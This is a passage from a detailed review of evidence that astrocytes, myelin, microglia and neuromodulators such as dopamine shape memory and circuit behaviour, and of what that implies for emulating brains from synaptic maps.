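Noradrenaline therefore has two opposite effects in this circuit. It quickly makes the fish swim harder, mainly through β receptors, and then makes it stop swimming, through α1 receptors and the astroglia. Blocking α1 receptors with drugs reduced passivity and left the extra effort intact, while blocking β receptors mostly removed the extra effort. Circuits of neurons often use a similar arrangement, called feedforward inhibition, in which one signal excites a target and inhibits it milliseconds later.

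These results are good evidence that astroglia have a computational role, because they roughly meet Craver and colleagues' three conditions. Astroglial calcium rises when swimming is futile, suppressing the rise shortens the time fish stay passive, and stimulating the astroglia with light makes fish passive. The suppression was also fairly selective, because the extra calcium pump that Chen and colleagues gave the astroglia reduced the large rise during futile swimming but left small local calcium events in place. The fish otherwise behaved much like their siblings.

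Caffeine reduced the response of the swim-suppressing neurons but did not abolish it. Either the drug blocked the adenosine receptors incompletely, or another pathway also contributes.

A model might reproduce this behaviour without simulating astroglia by using a delayed inhibitory signal. It would still need a slow variable that adds up recent failed swimming attempts, because the signal would have to depend on them.

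The same circuit also responds to low oxygen. In *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* (2026), destroying the noradrenaline neurons nearly eliminated the effect of low oxygen on fast activity in both neurons and astroglia. That experiment removed neurons, so it cannot show how much the astroglia contribute.

### Astrocytes that change their own sensitivity

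Results from flies suggest that astrocytes do more than pass noradrenaline's effect on to synapses, which makes it harder for a modeller to replace them with a delay. In *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, the preprint of the third *Science* paper, Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) studied astrocytes in the nerve cord of fly larvae. They blocked neuronal spikes with a toxin and added one transmitter at a time. At first, the astrocytes responded only to tyramine and octopamine, the fly's counterparts of noradrenaline. About three minutes after exposure to tyramine, they also responded to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine and GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter.

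Tyramine makes astrocytes sensitive to dopamine by keeping more dopamine receptors on their surface. Astrocytes continually pull these receptors inside, and tyramine slows this removal by lowering the level of an internal messenger called cAMP. A calcium rise of similar size, produced through an artificial channel, did not make the astrocytes sensitive to anything. A simulated astrocyte with calcium as its only variable would therefore miss the effect.

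The change in sensitivity can reverse dopamine's effect on a circuit. Dopamine normally reduced the activity of the larva's dopamine neurons. After Guttenplan and colleagues used a drug to keep more receptors on cell surfaces, dopamine strongly increased the neurons' activity, unless the astrocytes lacked the dopamine receptor.

When rolled onto their backs, larvae whose astrocytes lacked the receptor took longer to turn over, although they crawled normally. Larvae also took longer to turn over when receptors were removed faster, and turned over more quickly when removal was slowed. These results fit the proposed mechanism, but the experiments changed the receptors directly and did not show that the larva's own tyramine makes its astrocytes sensitive during this movement.

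Noradrenaline likewise made cultured rat astrocytes respond to doses of dopamine that had been too weak to affect them. This is weaker evidence than the fly work because cells in a dish can behave differently from cells in a brain.

Raised calcium in astrocytes can inhibit or activate neurons. *More Than Mortar*, a review of glia, describes earlier work in which tyramine and octopamine raised calcium in fly astrocytes and so inhibited dopamine neurons. In The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*, Guttenplan contrasts this with his own study, in which sensitised astrocytes had raised calcium and activated neurons. He concludes that neuroscientists need separate rules for astrocytes and cannot reuse the ones for neurons.

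Marc Freeman, who led the fly study, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) that firing patterns can change dramatically while the connections between neurons stay exactly the same. This is true of neuromodulation in general, but his study adds that the recent chemical history of the glia can determine which way the firing changes.

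### The case against gliotransmission

The best-known evidence against gliotransmission comes from mice that lack IP3R2, the channel that IP3 opens to release calcium from the internal store. Astrocytes appeared to have no other type of IP3 channel, so if their calcium signals matter for behaviour, removing IP3R2 should have visible effects.

Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy (2014), in *Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal pathways*, bred mice that lacked the IP3R2 channel in 82% of astrocytes in the hippocampus and 90% in the cortex. In brain slices, a mixture of three drugs raised calcium in 84 of 97 normal astrocytes but in only 2 of 63 from the altered mice. The altered mice still performed normally on tests of anxiety, depression-like behaviour, coordination, startle and spatial learning.

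On an elevated maze, where anxious mice avoid the open arms, the altered mice spent 29.9% of their time in the open arms and the controls 32.8%. With about 25 mice in each group, the published means and errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 7.6 percentage points below the controls to 1.8 above, which rules out a large difference but not a modest one.

Earlier studies of mice lacking IP3R2 in all cells disagreed about whether its absence changes synaptic plasticity and related processes. Petravicz and colleagues counted as many publications reporting a change as reporting no change.

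Ken McCarthy, a co-author of the 2014 study, and Todd Fiacco set out the sceptical case in 2018. They argued that the experiments cited as evidence for gliotransmission used techniques too blunt to support the newer suggestion that it depends on precise timing and location. They also pointed out that calcium waves do not spread between astrocytes in healthy tissue, that astrocytes seem to lack the machinery neurons use to release transmitter, and that the evidence for D-serine release had collapsed. They concluded that calcium-dependent transmitter release occurs only in neurons in a healthy brain.

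Savtchouk and Volterra replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience* with *Gliotransmission*. They pointed to positive results from many laboratories and challenged the assumptions behind the negative ones, above all that deleting IP3R2 removes every calcium signal that could trigger release.

### Residual calcium

That assumption is weak. Petravicz and colleagues measured calcium only in the astrocytes' cell bodies, but astrocytes contact synapses through fine branches. Calcium can enter those branches from outside the cell without using the internal store. Cheli and colleagues describe one such route, a channel called TRPA1, which produces small local signals in the branches and none in the cell body. An astrocyte could therefore show no calcium signal in the 2014 recordings while still signalling at its synapses.

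Petravicz and colleagues had some reason to think otherwise, since several studies they cite found that IP3R2 was necessary for calcium responses in the branches as well as the cell body. The deletion therefore probably removed much of the branches' response to transmitters, but those studies do not show that it removed all calcium activity there.

Residual calcium alone probably does not reconcile the null result with the 2025 mouse study. The α1 receptors in that study work through IP3, so the altered mice should have lost much of noradrenaline's weakening effect on hippocampal synapses. Yet they learned to find a hidden platform in a water maze as well as other mice. Perhaps the weakening matters little in that task. The mice also grew up without the channel, so other mechanisms may have compensated. The 2014 calcium test used three other drugs, so it does not show how much of the response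 to noradrenaline survived.

### Glutamate release and the dispute in 2026

Glutamate has been the most disputed gliotransmitter. To release it as neurons do, an astrocyte would need proteins that load glutamate into small packets called vesicles. *Lack of Evidence for Vesicular Glutamate Transporter Expression in Mouse Astrocytes* pointed out that reports of these proteins in astrocytes relied largely on staining with antibodies, which can bind to the wrong protein.

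de Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS*, offered an explanation for the conflicting results. They sorted hippocampal astrocytes by gene activity into nine groups and found the release machinery in only one. Astrocytes of this kind released glutamate in less than a second at particular spots, and deleting a loading protein from astrocytes suppressed the release. A laboratory that averaged over all astrocytes, or sampled the wrong part of the hippocampus, could easily have missed them. Savtchouk and Volterra are both among the paper's authors, so confirmation from a laboratory outside the dispute would be especially valuable.

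By late 2026 the dispute over gliotransmission had narrowed. Cheli and colleagues, writing in November, treat it as an established function of astrocytes and ask how it works. The case for the noradrenaline and adenosine pathway is now strong, because closely related versions appear in fish and mice and the experimenters intervened at nearly every step. It is much less certain how often ordinary synaptic activity triggers release from an astrocyte without a burst of noradrenaline, and whether it can trigger release at one branch without involving the rest of the cell.

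The answer affects how much detail an emulation needs. Noradrenaline raises calcium in nearly all the astrocytes of a region at about the same time, so one slowly changing adenosine level per region might adequately replace them. Simulating glutamate release within a second at particular spots would require the positions and types of individual astrocytes, which a map of neurons and their synapses does not contain.

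## Evidence that glia matter for memory and behaviour

Most experiments on glia and memory use fear conditioning. A mouse hears a sound, or explores a new box, and gets a mild electric shock through the floor. When it hears the sound or enters the box again, it freezes, and researchers measure memory by how much time it spends frozen. If the sound is then repeated many times without a shock, the freezing fades. This is called extinction. It is new learning rather than erasure of the old memory, since the freezing returns when the mouse hears the sound back in the box where it was shocked.

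### Amygdala astrocytes during recall

Bukalo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory*, studied the basolateral amygdala, a region long linked to fear. In up to 17 mice trained to associate a sound with a shock, astrocyte calcium there rose in response to the shock during training, and later to the sound alone when the mice recalled the shock. The response shrank with extinction and returned when the mice started freezing again.

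To test whether this calcium has any effect, the team gave the astrocytes one of two artificial receptors that respond to the drug CNO. The hM3Dq receptor makes calcium surge within about ten minutes, then keeps it low for at least two hours. Half an hour after the drug, even a shock produced almost no response. The team tested memory during this quiet period. The hM4Di receptor, which silences neurons, raises calcium activity in these astrocytes. The mice got the drug before the extinction session and none the next day.

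| Receptor | Astrocyte calcium in the session | Mice with receptor / controls | Freezing at first recall | Freezing next day, no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hM3Dq | Low | 11 / 9 | Less than controls | More than controls |
| hM4Di | High | 12 / 9 | More than controls | More than controls |

More freezing on the second day means extinction had failed. With hM3Dq, giving the drug before or just after the original training had no effect, so the disturbance interfered with recalling and updating the memory rather than with forming it.

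Destroying the astrocytes would have been much less informative, because it would also have cut off the neurons' metabolic support, which alone could impair memory. In this experiment the astrocytes stayed alive, and mice froze less at first recall when calcium was low and more when it was high. Losing metabolic support might make a mouse forget the sound, but it would not easily make the mouse freeze more than normal.

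The neurons' behaviour also counts against a failure of supply. With hM3Dq active, Bukalo and colleagues found no change in spontaneous neuronal activity in brain slices, or in the amygdala neurons' overall response to the sound. But recordings of individual neurons, from 8 mice without the drug and 7 with it, showed that fewer neurons in the drugged mice had become excited by the sound as a result of training. A decoder, a program trained to work out from neural activity whether the sound is playing, never did as well on the drugged mice, however many neurons it used. The team estimated that each neuron in these mice carried about a third less information about the sound (0.20 against 0.31 on their scale). The region was about as active as before, only less informative, whereas a starved region would probably go quiet or fire erratically.

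The extinction result is harder to interpret. Extinction may need astrocyte calcium to follow a particular time course, so that either raising or lowering it impairs extinction. But any strong disturbance might have the same effect. The effect of changing astrocyte calcium also seems to differ between brain regions. *Astrocytes in Fear Memory Processing*, a review, describes hippocampal work in which suppressing astrocyte calcium impaired extinction and enhancing it helped.

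Neither receptor held calcium at its average level, so this was not a clamp test. It shows that the level of astrocyte calcium matters for recall, but not whether a constant, normal level would be enough.

### A trace that lasts for days

Bukalo and colleagues disturbed astrocytes throughout the region, while other groups look for small sets of astrocytes linked to a particular memory, by analogy with the engram, the group of neurons that are active during learning and again during recall. They usually find these astrocytes through *Fos*, a gene that switches on in cells that have recently been active. Using genetic engineering, researchers can make cells that express *Fos* at a chosen time produce a fluorescent marker or an artificial receptor.

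Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, tagged astrocytes in this way across the whole mouse brain. Neurons switched on *Fos* both during the shocks and when the mice recalled them a day later. Astrocytes hardly responded to the shocks, but many switched on *Fos* during recall, especially in the amygdala.

The delay seems to come from noradrenaline receptors. After the shocks, amygdala astrocytes roughly doubled their expression of the gene for one type, the β1 receptor. Expression stayed high for three days and was back to normal by day 14. Noradrenaline released during recall therefore affected the astrocytes more strongly than noradrenaline released by the shocks. The noradrenaline also had to coincide with activity in amygdala neurons. Dewa and colleagues tagged few astrocytes when they artificially excited either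 the noradrenaline neurons or the amygdala neurons alone, but many when they excited both together.

The team then silenced only the astrocytes that had been active during recall, using a stronger version of iβARK, the protein that Lefton and colleagues used to suppress astrocyte calcium. The 11 treated mice froze less at their second recall than at their first, while 13 controls with an inactive version of the protein kept freezing. The published test compares each group with its own earlier score, which is weaker evidence than comparing the two groups directly.

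The version of *The astrocytic ensemble is a multiday eligibility trace stabilizing memory* that *Nature* first rejected did not include the silencing experiment. In the journal's review file, one referee complained that nothing showed the tagged astrocytes to be important for memory "or to anything". The same referee accepted the paper once it included the experiment.

Dewa and colleagues also gave amygdala astrocytes in mice extra β1 receptors, which roughly tripled the number of astrocytes that switched on *Fos* during recall. After a single shock, these mice froze a normal amount at the first recall test and more than controls at the second (13 mice in each group). After three shocks, they froze more than controls in a box where they had never been shocked (14 mice against 13). Activating more astrocytes during recall therefore seems to have made the memory stronger and less precise.

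Because the first recall was normal, Dewa and colleagues doubt that the astrocytes store the content of the memory. They think the astrocytes mark a circuit for a few days so that its memories are stabilised if the experience repeats. An emulation might need only one slow variable per astrocyte, or per region, to reproduce this. Without that variable, the emulation could recall what the original animal knew but might be worse at keeping new memories. This would be a flaw even in an emulation that only had to behave like a typical member of its species.

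### Reactivating astrocytes tagged during learning

Williamson and colleagues in Benjamin Deneen's laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston used astrocytes to trigger what looks like recall in mice (described in The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall*). They tagged hippocampal astrocytes that switched on *Fos* around the time of fear conditioning, which made up 10% to 20% of the astrocytes in the areas they examined. Reactivating these cells made mice freeze in a box where they had never had a shock. Reactivating astrocytes with no link to the memory had no effect.

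Removing the gene *NFIA* from the tagged astrocytes stopped the mice from recalling the shocks. Directly activating the engram neurons brought the freezing back, so the memory still existed. The astrocytes appear to help a mouse recall a memory stored in its neurons. This could matter a great deal for copying an individual, because the scan would have to record which astrocytes go with which memories.

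Another experiment in the study is less convincing because the team deleted *Fos* itself from astrocytes before training. The deletion weakened memory, but Yongjie Yang, a neuroscientist at Tufts University who was not involved in the study, pointed out that it might have changed the astrocytes' general health.

AstroLight, a tool from Marta Navarrete's laboratory in Madrid, tags astrocytes by their calcium instead of by *Fos*. A cell switches on the added gene only if its calcium is high while blue light shines on it, so the experimenter can choose precisely when to tag cells. *Catching astrocyte ensembles* (Serra, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2024) used the tool in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Mice learned that a flash of light meant sugar water was available at one of two places. The team tagged the astrocytes active at one of the places and later reactivated them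 with light.

Brzostowicki (2026), in *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’*, reports that the mice then more strongly preferred the place they had already favoured, and that they visited the two places more evenly when the team silenced the same cells. The evidence that the tagged cells steer a mouse towards one particular place is weaker. The supplement to the preprint, also called *Catching Astrocyte Ensembles*, lists 9 mice with astrocytes tagged during reward, 6 tagged without reward, 10 controls and 7 in which light stimulated astrocytes indiscriminately. During stimulation, the 9 mice showed no significant difference between the place linked to their tagged cells and the other one. The groups are small, but the task usefully complements the shock experiments because it involves no fear.

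### The astroengram debate

Navarrete calls the astrocytes' part of a memory trace the "astroengram" and says that astrocytes are necessary and sufficient for memory. Brzostowicki reports that other researchers are more cautious. Jun Nagai, who led the work on the multiday trace, thinks it is too early to include astrocytes in the engram.

Nagai's main reason is that stricter experiments support the role of neurons. In 2009, Sheena Josselyn's group destroyed the neurons that fear learning had recruited, and the memory disappeared. Destroying a similar number of random neurons had no effect. In 2012, Steve Ramirez and colleagues reactivated such neurons and made mice freeze in a place where they had never been shocked. No experiment shows that astrocytes alone can switch a memory on or off in this way. The Baylor result looks similar to Ramirez's, but activating the tagged astrocytes also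 made the engram neurons more active, so the memory may have come entirely from the neurons.

Ciaran Murphy-Royal of the University of Montreal raises a different problem, that fear tasks may confuse memory with emotional state. His group reduced the receptors for adrenaline-like signals on amygdala astrocytes, and the mice became fearless, walking to the edge of a high platform and looking over. A mouse like that might freeze less after a shock even if it remembered the shock perfectly well. Bukalo and colleagues partly answer this objection, since hM3Dq did not affect several measures of anxiety or the freezing that mice show without a cue. Some evidence also comes from other kinds of task:

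- Besides the AstroLight study, Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *More Than Glue* describes a 2026 preprint by Julia Pai and colleagues in which astrocytes contributed to reward-driven choices in mice.
- *An astrocytic ensemble at vHip-NAc synapses modulates cognitive impairments* (2025) found that THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, no longer impaired spatial learning when the researchers damped the extra calcium it caused in one set of astrocytes.
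- According to Asher and Goshen (2025), in *Astrocytes as Active Participants in Memory*, mice without the calcium channel IP3R2 had poor remote memory (memory tested long after learning) for objects and places as well as for fear. Petravicz and colleagues had found normal spatial learning in similar mice, so the deficit may appear only with time.

The tools are a third source of doubt, because they were mostly designed for neurons and can behave unpredictably in astrocytes. For example, Imrie and Farhy-Tselnicker (2025), in *Astrocyte regulation of behavioral outputs*, warn that the brief calcium surge caused by hM3Dq gives way to lasting suppression, so a study that uses it to activate astrocytes may be suppressing them by the time the mouse is tested. Asher and Goshen say that the light-sensitive channel usually used to stimulate astrocytes does not mimic their natural activity. They describe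 a study in which it weakened fear memories, whereas Imrie and Farhy-Tselnicker cite work in the same part of the hippocampus in which artificial activation, by light or by hM3Dq, made it easier to strengthen synapses.

To settle the debate, researchers would have to tag the astrocytes active during learning, reactivate them while silencing the surrounding neurons, and see whether the mouse still recalls the memory. They would need to confirm that the neurons were silent, that astrocyte calcium rose, and that the mouse froze only at the cue it had learned to fear. Dheeraj Roy of the University at Buffalo thinks a version of this is already possible in principle. Nagai says the field still lacks a tool that can switch astrocyte signalling on and off at precise times.

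Murphy-Royal doubts that the experiment would work even then. Neurons produce the freezing, so a mouse with silent engram neurons might not freeze even if its astrocytes held the whole memory. This seems right, so a negative result would prove little.

A replay test would be more useful for deciding what to put in an emulation. An experimenter could record a mouse's astrocyte activity in a box that contains food, then replay it while the mouse is in a box it has learned to fear. If the mouse still froze normally, a few regional variables could probably replace the astrocytes in the emulation. The test would need even finer control than the experiment that Roy and Nagai discuss.

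### A model in which astrocytes store memories

In 2025 Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov published a theory in which astrocytes do hold memories. Their *Neuron–Astrocyte Associative Memory* builds on the Hopfield network, a simple model that recovers a stored pattern from an incomplete version of it. Each of N neurons has a state xᵢ of +1 or −1, and each stored pattern μ is a list of such values, ξᵢ^μ. The overlap between the current state and a pattern is m_μ = Σⱼ ξⱼ^μ xⱼ, and neuron i receives the input

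hᵢ = Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ m_μ

If the state matches one pattern, that pattern contributes N to the sum. Each unrelated pattern contributes about √N, with a random sign, so K of them add up to noise of about √(KN). Recall fails once this noise is comparable to N, which limits K to some fraction of N.

The new model adds a variable for each synapse, sᵢⱼ, and one for the calcium in the astrocyte process that wraps it, pᵢⱼ. Leaving out constants and external inputs, the equations are:

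dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ g(sᵢⱼ) φ(xⱼ)

dsᵢⱼ/dt = −sᵢⱼ + φ(xᵢ) φ(xⱼ) + ψ(pᵢⱼ)

dpᵢⱼ/dt = −pᵢⱼ + Σₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗ ψ(pₖₗ) + g(sᵢⱼ)

Here x varies continuously, and g, φ and ψ are fixed functions that shape each signal. Activity in two neurons drives their synapse, the synapse raises calcium in its astrocyte process, and calcium feeds back on the synapse. The important term is T, which describes how strongly calcium in the process at one synapse affects the process at another. The memories are in T. With suitable settings, each synapse comes to depend on pairs of neurons elsewhere in the network, and the input to neuron i becomes roughly

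hᵢ = Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ m_μ³

Cubing the overlaps makes the best match stand out. In a network of 1,000 neurons, a matching pattern has an overlap of 1,000 and a typical unrelated one about 32, a ratio of about 32 to 1. After cubing, the ratio is about 32,000 to 1. For N neurons and K patterns, the cubed signal is N³ and the noise is about √K·N^1.5, so the limit on K grows as N³ instead of N.

The extra capacity comes from having more couplings in which to store information. T has about N⁴ entries, and storing N³ patterns of N bits each takes N⁴ bits, so each coupling holds about as much as a synapse does in the original network. To reach this capacity, a real astrocyte would have to adjust the couplings between its processes fairly independently and preserve them for as long as the memory lasts. That seems doubtful, because calcium can reach a distant process only by passing through nearer parts of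 the cell.

Nobody has tested the theory directly. Yamamoto and Takano (2025), in *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, are sympathetic to it but say its predictions need to be tested in experiments. One test would be to stop calcium from moving between astrocyte processes, without changing what each process does at its own synapse, and see whether old memories disappear.

The brain may not need astrocytes for high memory capacity. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network with only standard synapses whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of its hidden neurons, which neither receive the input nor show the output. In another model, *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (2026), astrocytes multiply the strength of existing connections and so favour whichever stored pattern fits best. This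 more modest role agrees better with the experiments so far. But if Kozachkov and colleagues are right, even a perfect map of the synapses would miss some memories.

### Myelin and the timing of spikes

Oligodendrocytes, another type of glial cell, wrap axons in a fatty insulation called myelin, which makes spikes travel faster. Adult brains keep making myelin, and experience affects where it forms. Doubling a spike's speed from 1 to 2 metres per second cuts the time it takes to travel 10 millimetres from 10 milliseconds to 5. In the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, input decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so an input that arrives 5 milliseconds before another has shrunk to 37% of its initial size when the second arrives. New myelin could therefore determine whether two inputs together make a neuron fire, without changing any synapse.

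The best causal evidence that new myelin matters for memory is probably *Preservation of a remote fear memory requires new myelin formation* (Pan, Mayoral and colleagues, 2020). Mice that could not form new myelin remembered a shock normally soon after training but poorly weeks later. A drug that promotes myelin formation improved remote memory in normal mice, though it also made their fear less specific. Intervening in both directions strengthens the case, as it does for amygdala astrocytes. The effect is not confined to fear. McKenzie, Ohayon and colleagues had reported in *Motor skill learning requires active central myelination* (2014) that mice unable to make new oligodendrocytes failed to master a running wheel with unevenly spaced rungs.

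Neither experiment isolates the effect of timing, because oligodendrocytes also supply axons with fuel. If timing explains the results, a spiking network can accommodate it fairly easily. The fly model uses the same delay for every connection, but a modeller could give each connection its own. The rule by which experience changes those delays is unknown.

### Microglia and forgetting

Microglia are the brain's immune cells, and they also remove synapses. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2020), in *Microglia mediate forgetting via complement-dependent synaptic elimination*, found that mice forgot less of a fear memory over several weeks when the team depleted their microglia or stopped the cells from engulfing material. Depletion also stops everything else that microglia do, so the team tried leaving the microglia in place and making only the engram neurons produce CD55, a protein that blocks the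 immune tags marking synapses for removal. This also reduced forgetting, so a general effect of missing immune cells is an unlikely explanation.

An emulation could represent this process as a rule that deletes certain connections, without simulating any immune cells. The rule would be unnecessary for a run of a few seconds, but over months an emulation without it might retain fear memories that the original animal would have lost.

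## How neuromodulators reconfigure circuits

A neuromodulator can change what a circuit does within seconds, without adding or removing a connection. The best known are dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. Neuropeptides are the largest group, with more than a hundred members. Noradrenaline works partly through astrocytes, as the mouse and zebrafish experiments showed, but neurons also have receptors for all of these chemicals.

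### From release to a changed neuron

Neuromodulators mostly work by volume transmission, so one release can affect any cell with receptors close enough for the molecules to reach. For dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in movement and reward, Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024), in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*, describe roughly these steps:

1. A spike travels down a dopamine neuron's axon, which has many small swellings. Only about a quarter of them have the machinery to release dopamine.
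2. At some of those swellings, a vesicle opens and lets out a few thousand to tens of thousands of dopamine molecules.
3. The molecules spread through the fluid between cells. Their concentration probably falls from hundreds of millimoles per litre to nanomoles per litre within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres.
4. Some of them bind to receptors on nearby neurons, while transporter proteins on the dopamine axons take dopamine back up.
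5. The receptor switches on a G protein, a molecule on the inner side of the membrane, which opens or closes channels elsewhere in the membrane or starts slower chemical reactions.

Receptors of this kind are called G-protein-coupled receptors, and their effects vary. One type of dopamine receptor, D2, can open potassium channels within tens of milliseconds. Potassium then leaves the neuron, which lowers the neuron's voltage. In the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, this would lower the resting voltage V₀. If V₀ fell by 3 millivolts, the distance to the threshold would grow from 7 to 10 millivolts, and a resting neuron would need about 230 simultaneous synaptic inputs to fire instead of 160. The open channels would also make the membrane leakier, which would shorten the time constant T. D2 receptors on axons reduce transmitter release, so these would change w.

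Serotonin has 14 types of receptor, one of which is an ion channel that acts within milliseconds. Some types help to excite a neuron and others help to inhibit it. To predict what a neuromodulator will do, a modeller therefore has to know which receptors each neuron has, and a map of synapses doesn't show this.

### How far dopamine travels

A diffusing molecule moves at random, so it takes much longer to cover a long distance than a short one. In three dimensions, the time t it needs to cover a distance x is roughly

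t ≈ x² / 6D

where D is the diffusion constant. Ejdrup, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum*, put D for dopamine at 763 square micrometres per second. In brain tissue the molecules have to find their way around cells, which the model allows for by dividing D by the square of a number called the tortuosity, here 1.54. Over 20 micrometres, about the width of a large cell body, this gives

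D\* = 763 / 1.54² ≈ 322 µm²/s

t ≈ 20² / (6 × 322) ≈ 0.21 s

Doubling the distance a molecule has to diffuse quadruples the time it takes. Dopamine diffuses 1 micrometre in about half a millisecond, but would take 5 seconds to diffuse 100 micrometres and almost nine minutes to diffuse a millimetre.

Most dopamine molecules never get as far as 20 micrometres, because the transporters remove them first. The rate of uptake in the model is

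Vmax · C / (Km + C)

where C is the dopamine concentration, Vmax is the maximum rate and Km (0.21 micromoles per litre) is the concentration at which uptake runs at half its maximum. When C is far below Km, the transporters remove a fraction Vmax/Km of the dopamine per second. The average molecule then lasts for a time Km/Vmax, which differs between the upper (dorsal) and lower (ventral) striatum:

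| | Dorsal striatum | Ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Vmax (micromoles per litre per second) | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Average time before uptake | 35 ms | 105 ms |
| Typical distance covered in that time | 8 µm | 14 µm |
| Share of molecules left after 0.21 s | 0.3% | 14% |

These figures apply to low concentrations. A burst of spikes can release dopamine faster than the transporters remove it. When Ejdrup and colleagues simulated six spikes at 20 per second in a small block of dorsal striatum, the region with more than 100 nanomoles of dopamine per litre grew to about ten times the size of the block.

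The difference in uptake has a large effect even when the neurons fire steadily. Ejdrup and colleagues simulated a cube of tissue 100 micrometres across, with about 40,000 release sites. In the dorsal striatum, dopamine formed separate hot spots with almost none in between, while in the ventral striatum it built up to a lasting background level. The dorsal average was about 10 nanomoles per litre. According to this model, a clamp test that held dopamine at that level everywhere would create a state that hardly ever occurs in the dorsal striatum.

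### Broadcast or targeted release

An emulation may not need this much spatial detail if the receptors average it out. In the simulations, D1 receptors followed the dopamine concentration with a delay of about 50 milliseconds. D2 receptors took at least 5 seconds to return to normal after a burst, and when the dopamine neurons stopped firing for one second, the share of occupied D2 receptors fell only from 55% to 45%. If this is right, an emulation might be able to use a slowly changing average of dopamine for D2 receptors, but not for D1 receptors.

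It may not be right, because the model assumes that 7 nanomoles of dopamine per litre fills half the D2 receptors. Özçete and colleagues cite recordings from brain slices in which D2 receptors needed a brief pulse of about 100 micromoles per litre, more than 10,000 times as much. Timing could explain part of the difference, since a brief pulse has to be stronger than a steady level to fill the same receptors. But if D2 receptors are that insensitive in a living brain, they respond only close to a release site, and a regional average would miss most of what they detect.

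Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling*, question whether dopamine is broadcast at all. They grew mouse dopamine neurons with other neurons on a film of sensors that brighten when dopamine is present. Release appeared as spots about 2.4 micrometres across. About a third of the swellings along the dopamine axons released dopamine, and these tended to lie directly against another neuron's cell body or dendrites (the branches that receive input). Dopamine axons also seemed to grow preferentially toward cells with the right receptors. For cells that make D1 receptors, 97% of the stained nuclear material was within 2 micrometres of a dopamine axon, compared with 56% for cells in general.

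Bulumulla and colleagues acknowledge that neurons in a dish form contacts very readily. They also found clusters of dopamine receptors close to dopamine axons in intact brain tissue, which is stronger evidence. But Özçete and colleagues cite a microscopy study in which only about 1% of the swellings on dopamine axons had a synapse-like contact. The small spots also don't rule out a wider spread, because the sensor film reaches half of its full response at 268 nanomoles per litre and might barely register concentrations that a very sensitive receptor could detect.

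If dopamine acts mostly at contacts, an emulation could treat it as a slow kind of synapse, and a detailed enough scan could reveal many of its targets. If it acts mostly at a distance, the emulation has to calculate dopamine concentrations.

### The crab's stomach

Crabs have a cluster of about 26 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that controls the stomach. It produces two rhythms, a fast pyloric rhythm that pumps and filters food and a slower gastric mill rhythm for chewing. Eve Marder of Brandeis University and many others have studied the ganglion for decades, partly because it keeps producing these rhythms in a dish of salt water.

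*Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* describes how the pyloric rhythm arises. Three pacemaker neurons fire a burst together, which inhibits two other types of neuron, LP and PY. After the burst, LP and PY recover and fire, and then the pacemakers start again. The timing depends partly on how quickly each neuron recovers from inhibition. A potassium current called I_A slows recovery, so if a chemical weakens I_A in one neuron, that neuron fires earlier in the cycle even though its connections haven't changed.

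Dopamine changes I_A in this circuit. According to *Dopamine*, a review of its role in circuits for movement, it also changes at least three other membrane currents, the strength of the synapses and the part of the axon where spikes begin. The review also describes how neuromodulators bias individual neurons towards one rhythm or the other. The gastric mill rhythm runs only under certain conditions. In one crab preparation, described in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, a neuron that releases a particular neuropeptide into the ganglion starts it.

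A wiring diagram with one set of constants can therefore reproduce this ganglion in only one chemical state. To reproduce the ganglion's other rhythms, a model needs constants that depend on the neuromodulators present.

In a study from Marder's laboratory, *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015) removed the ganglion's neuromodulators by cutting off its modulatory input. Within 30 minutes, the pyloric rhythm slowed and the neurons fired at different points in the cycle, and these changes persisted. But *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* reports that the ganglion can recover after a prolonged loss of neuromodulators. The neurons presumably compensate by adjusting their own channels. An experimenter who looked only after the recovery might conclude that the neuromodulators had never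 mattered. An emulation with fixed constants would not recover in this way.

### Responses that the worm's wiring does not predict

The stomatogastric ganglion is small and specialised. A broader test comes from the nematode worm *C. elegans*, the first animal whose synapses researchers mapped completely. It has 302 neurons, 188 of them in the head. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated the head neurons one at a time with light, for half a second or less, and watched for calcium changes in the others over the next 30 seconds. In 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response.

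They then compared the responses with a model based on the wiring diagram. It took the strength of each connection from the anatomy, and whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory from gene activity. Measured responses tended to be larger when the model predicted large ones, but the overall agreement was poor. R² was below zero, which means the model's predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

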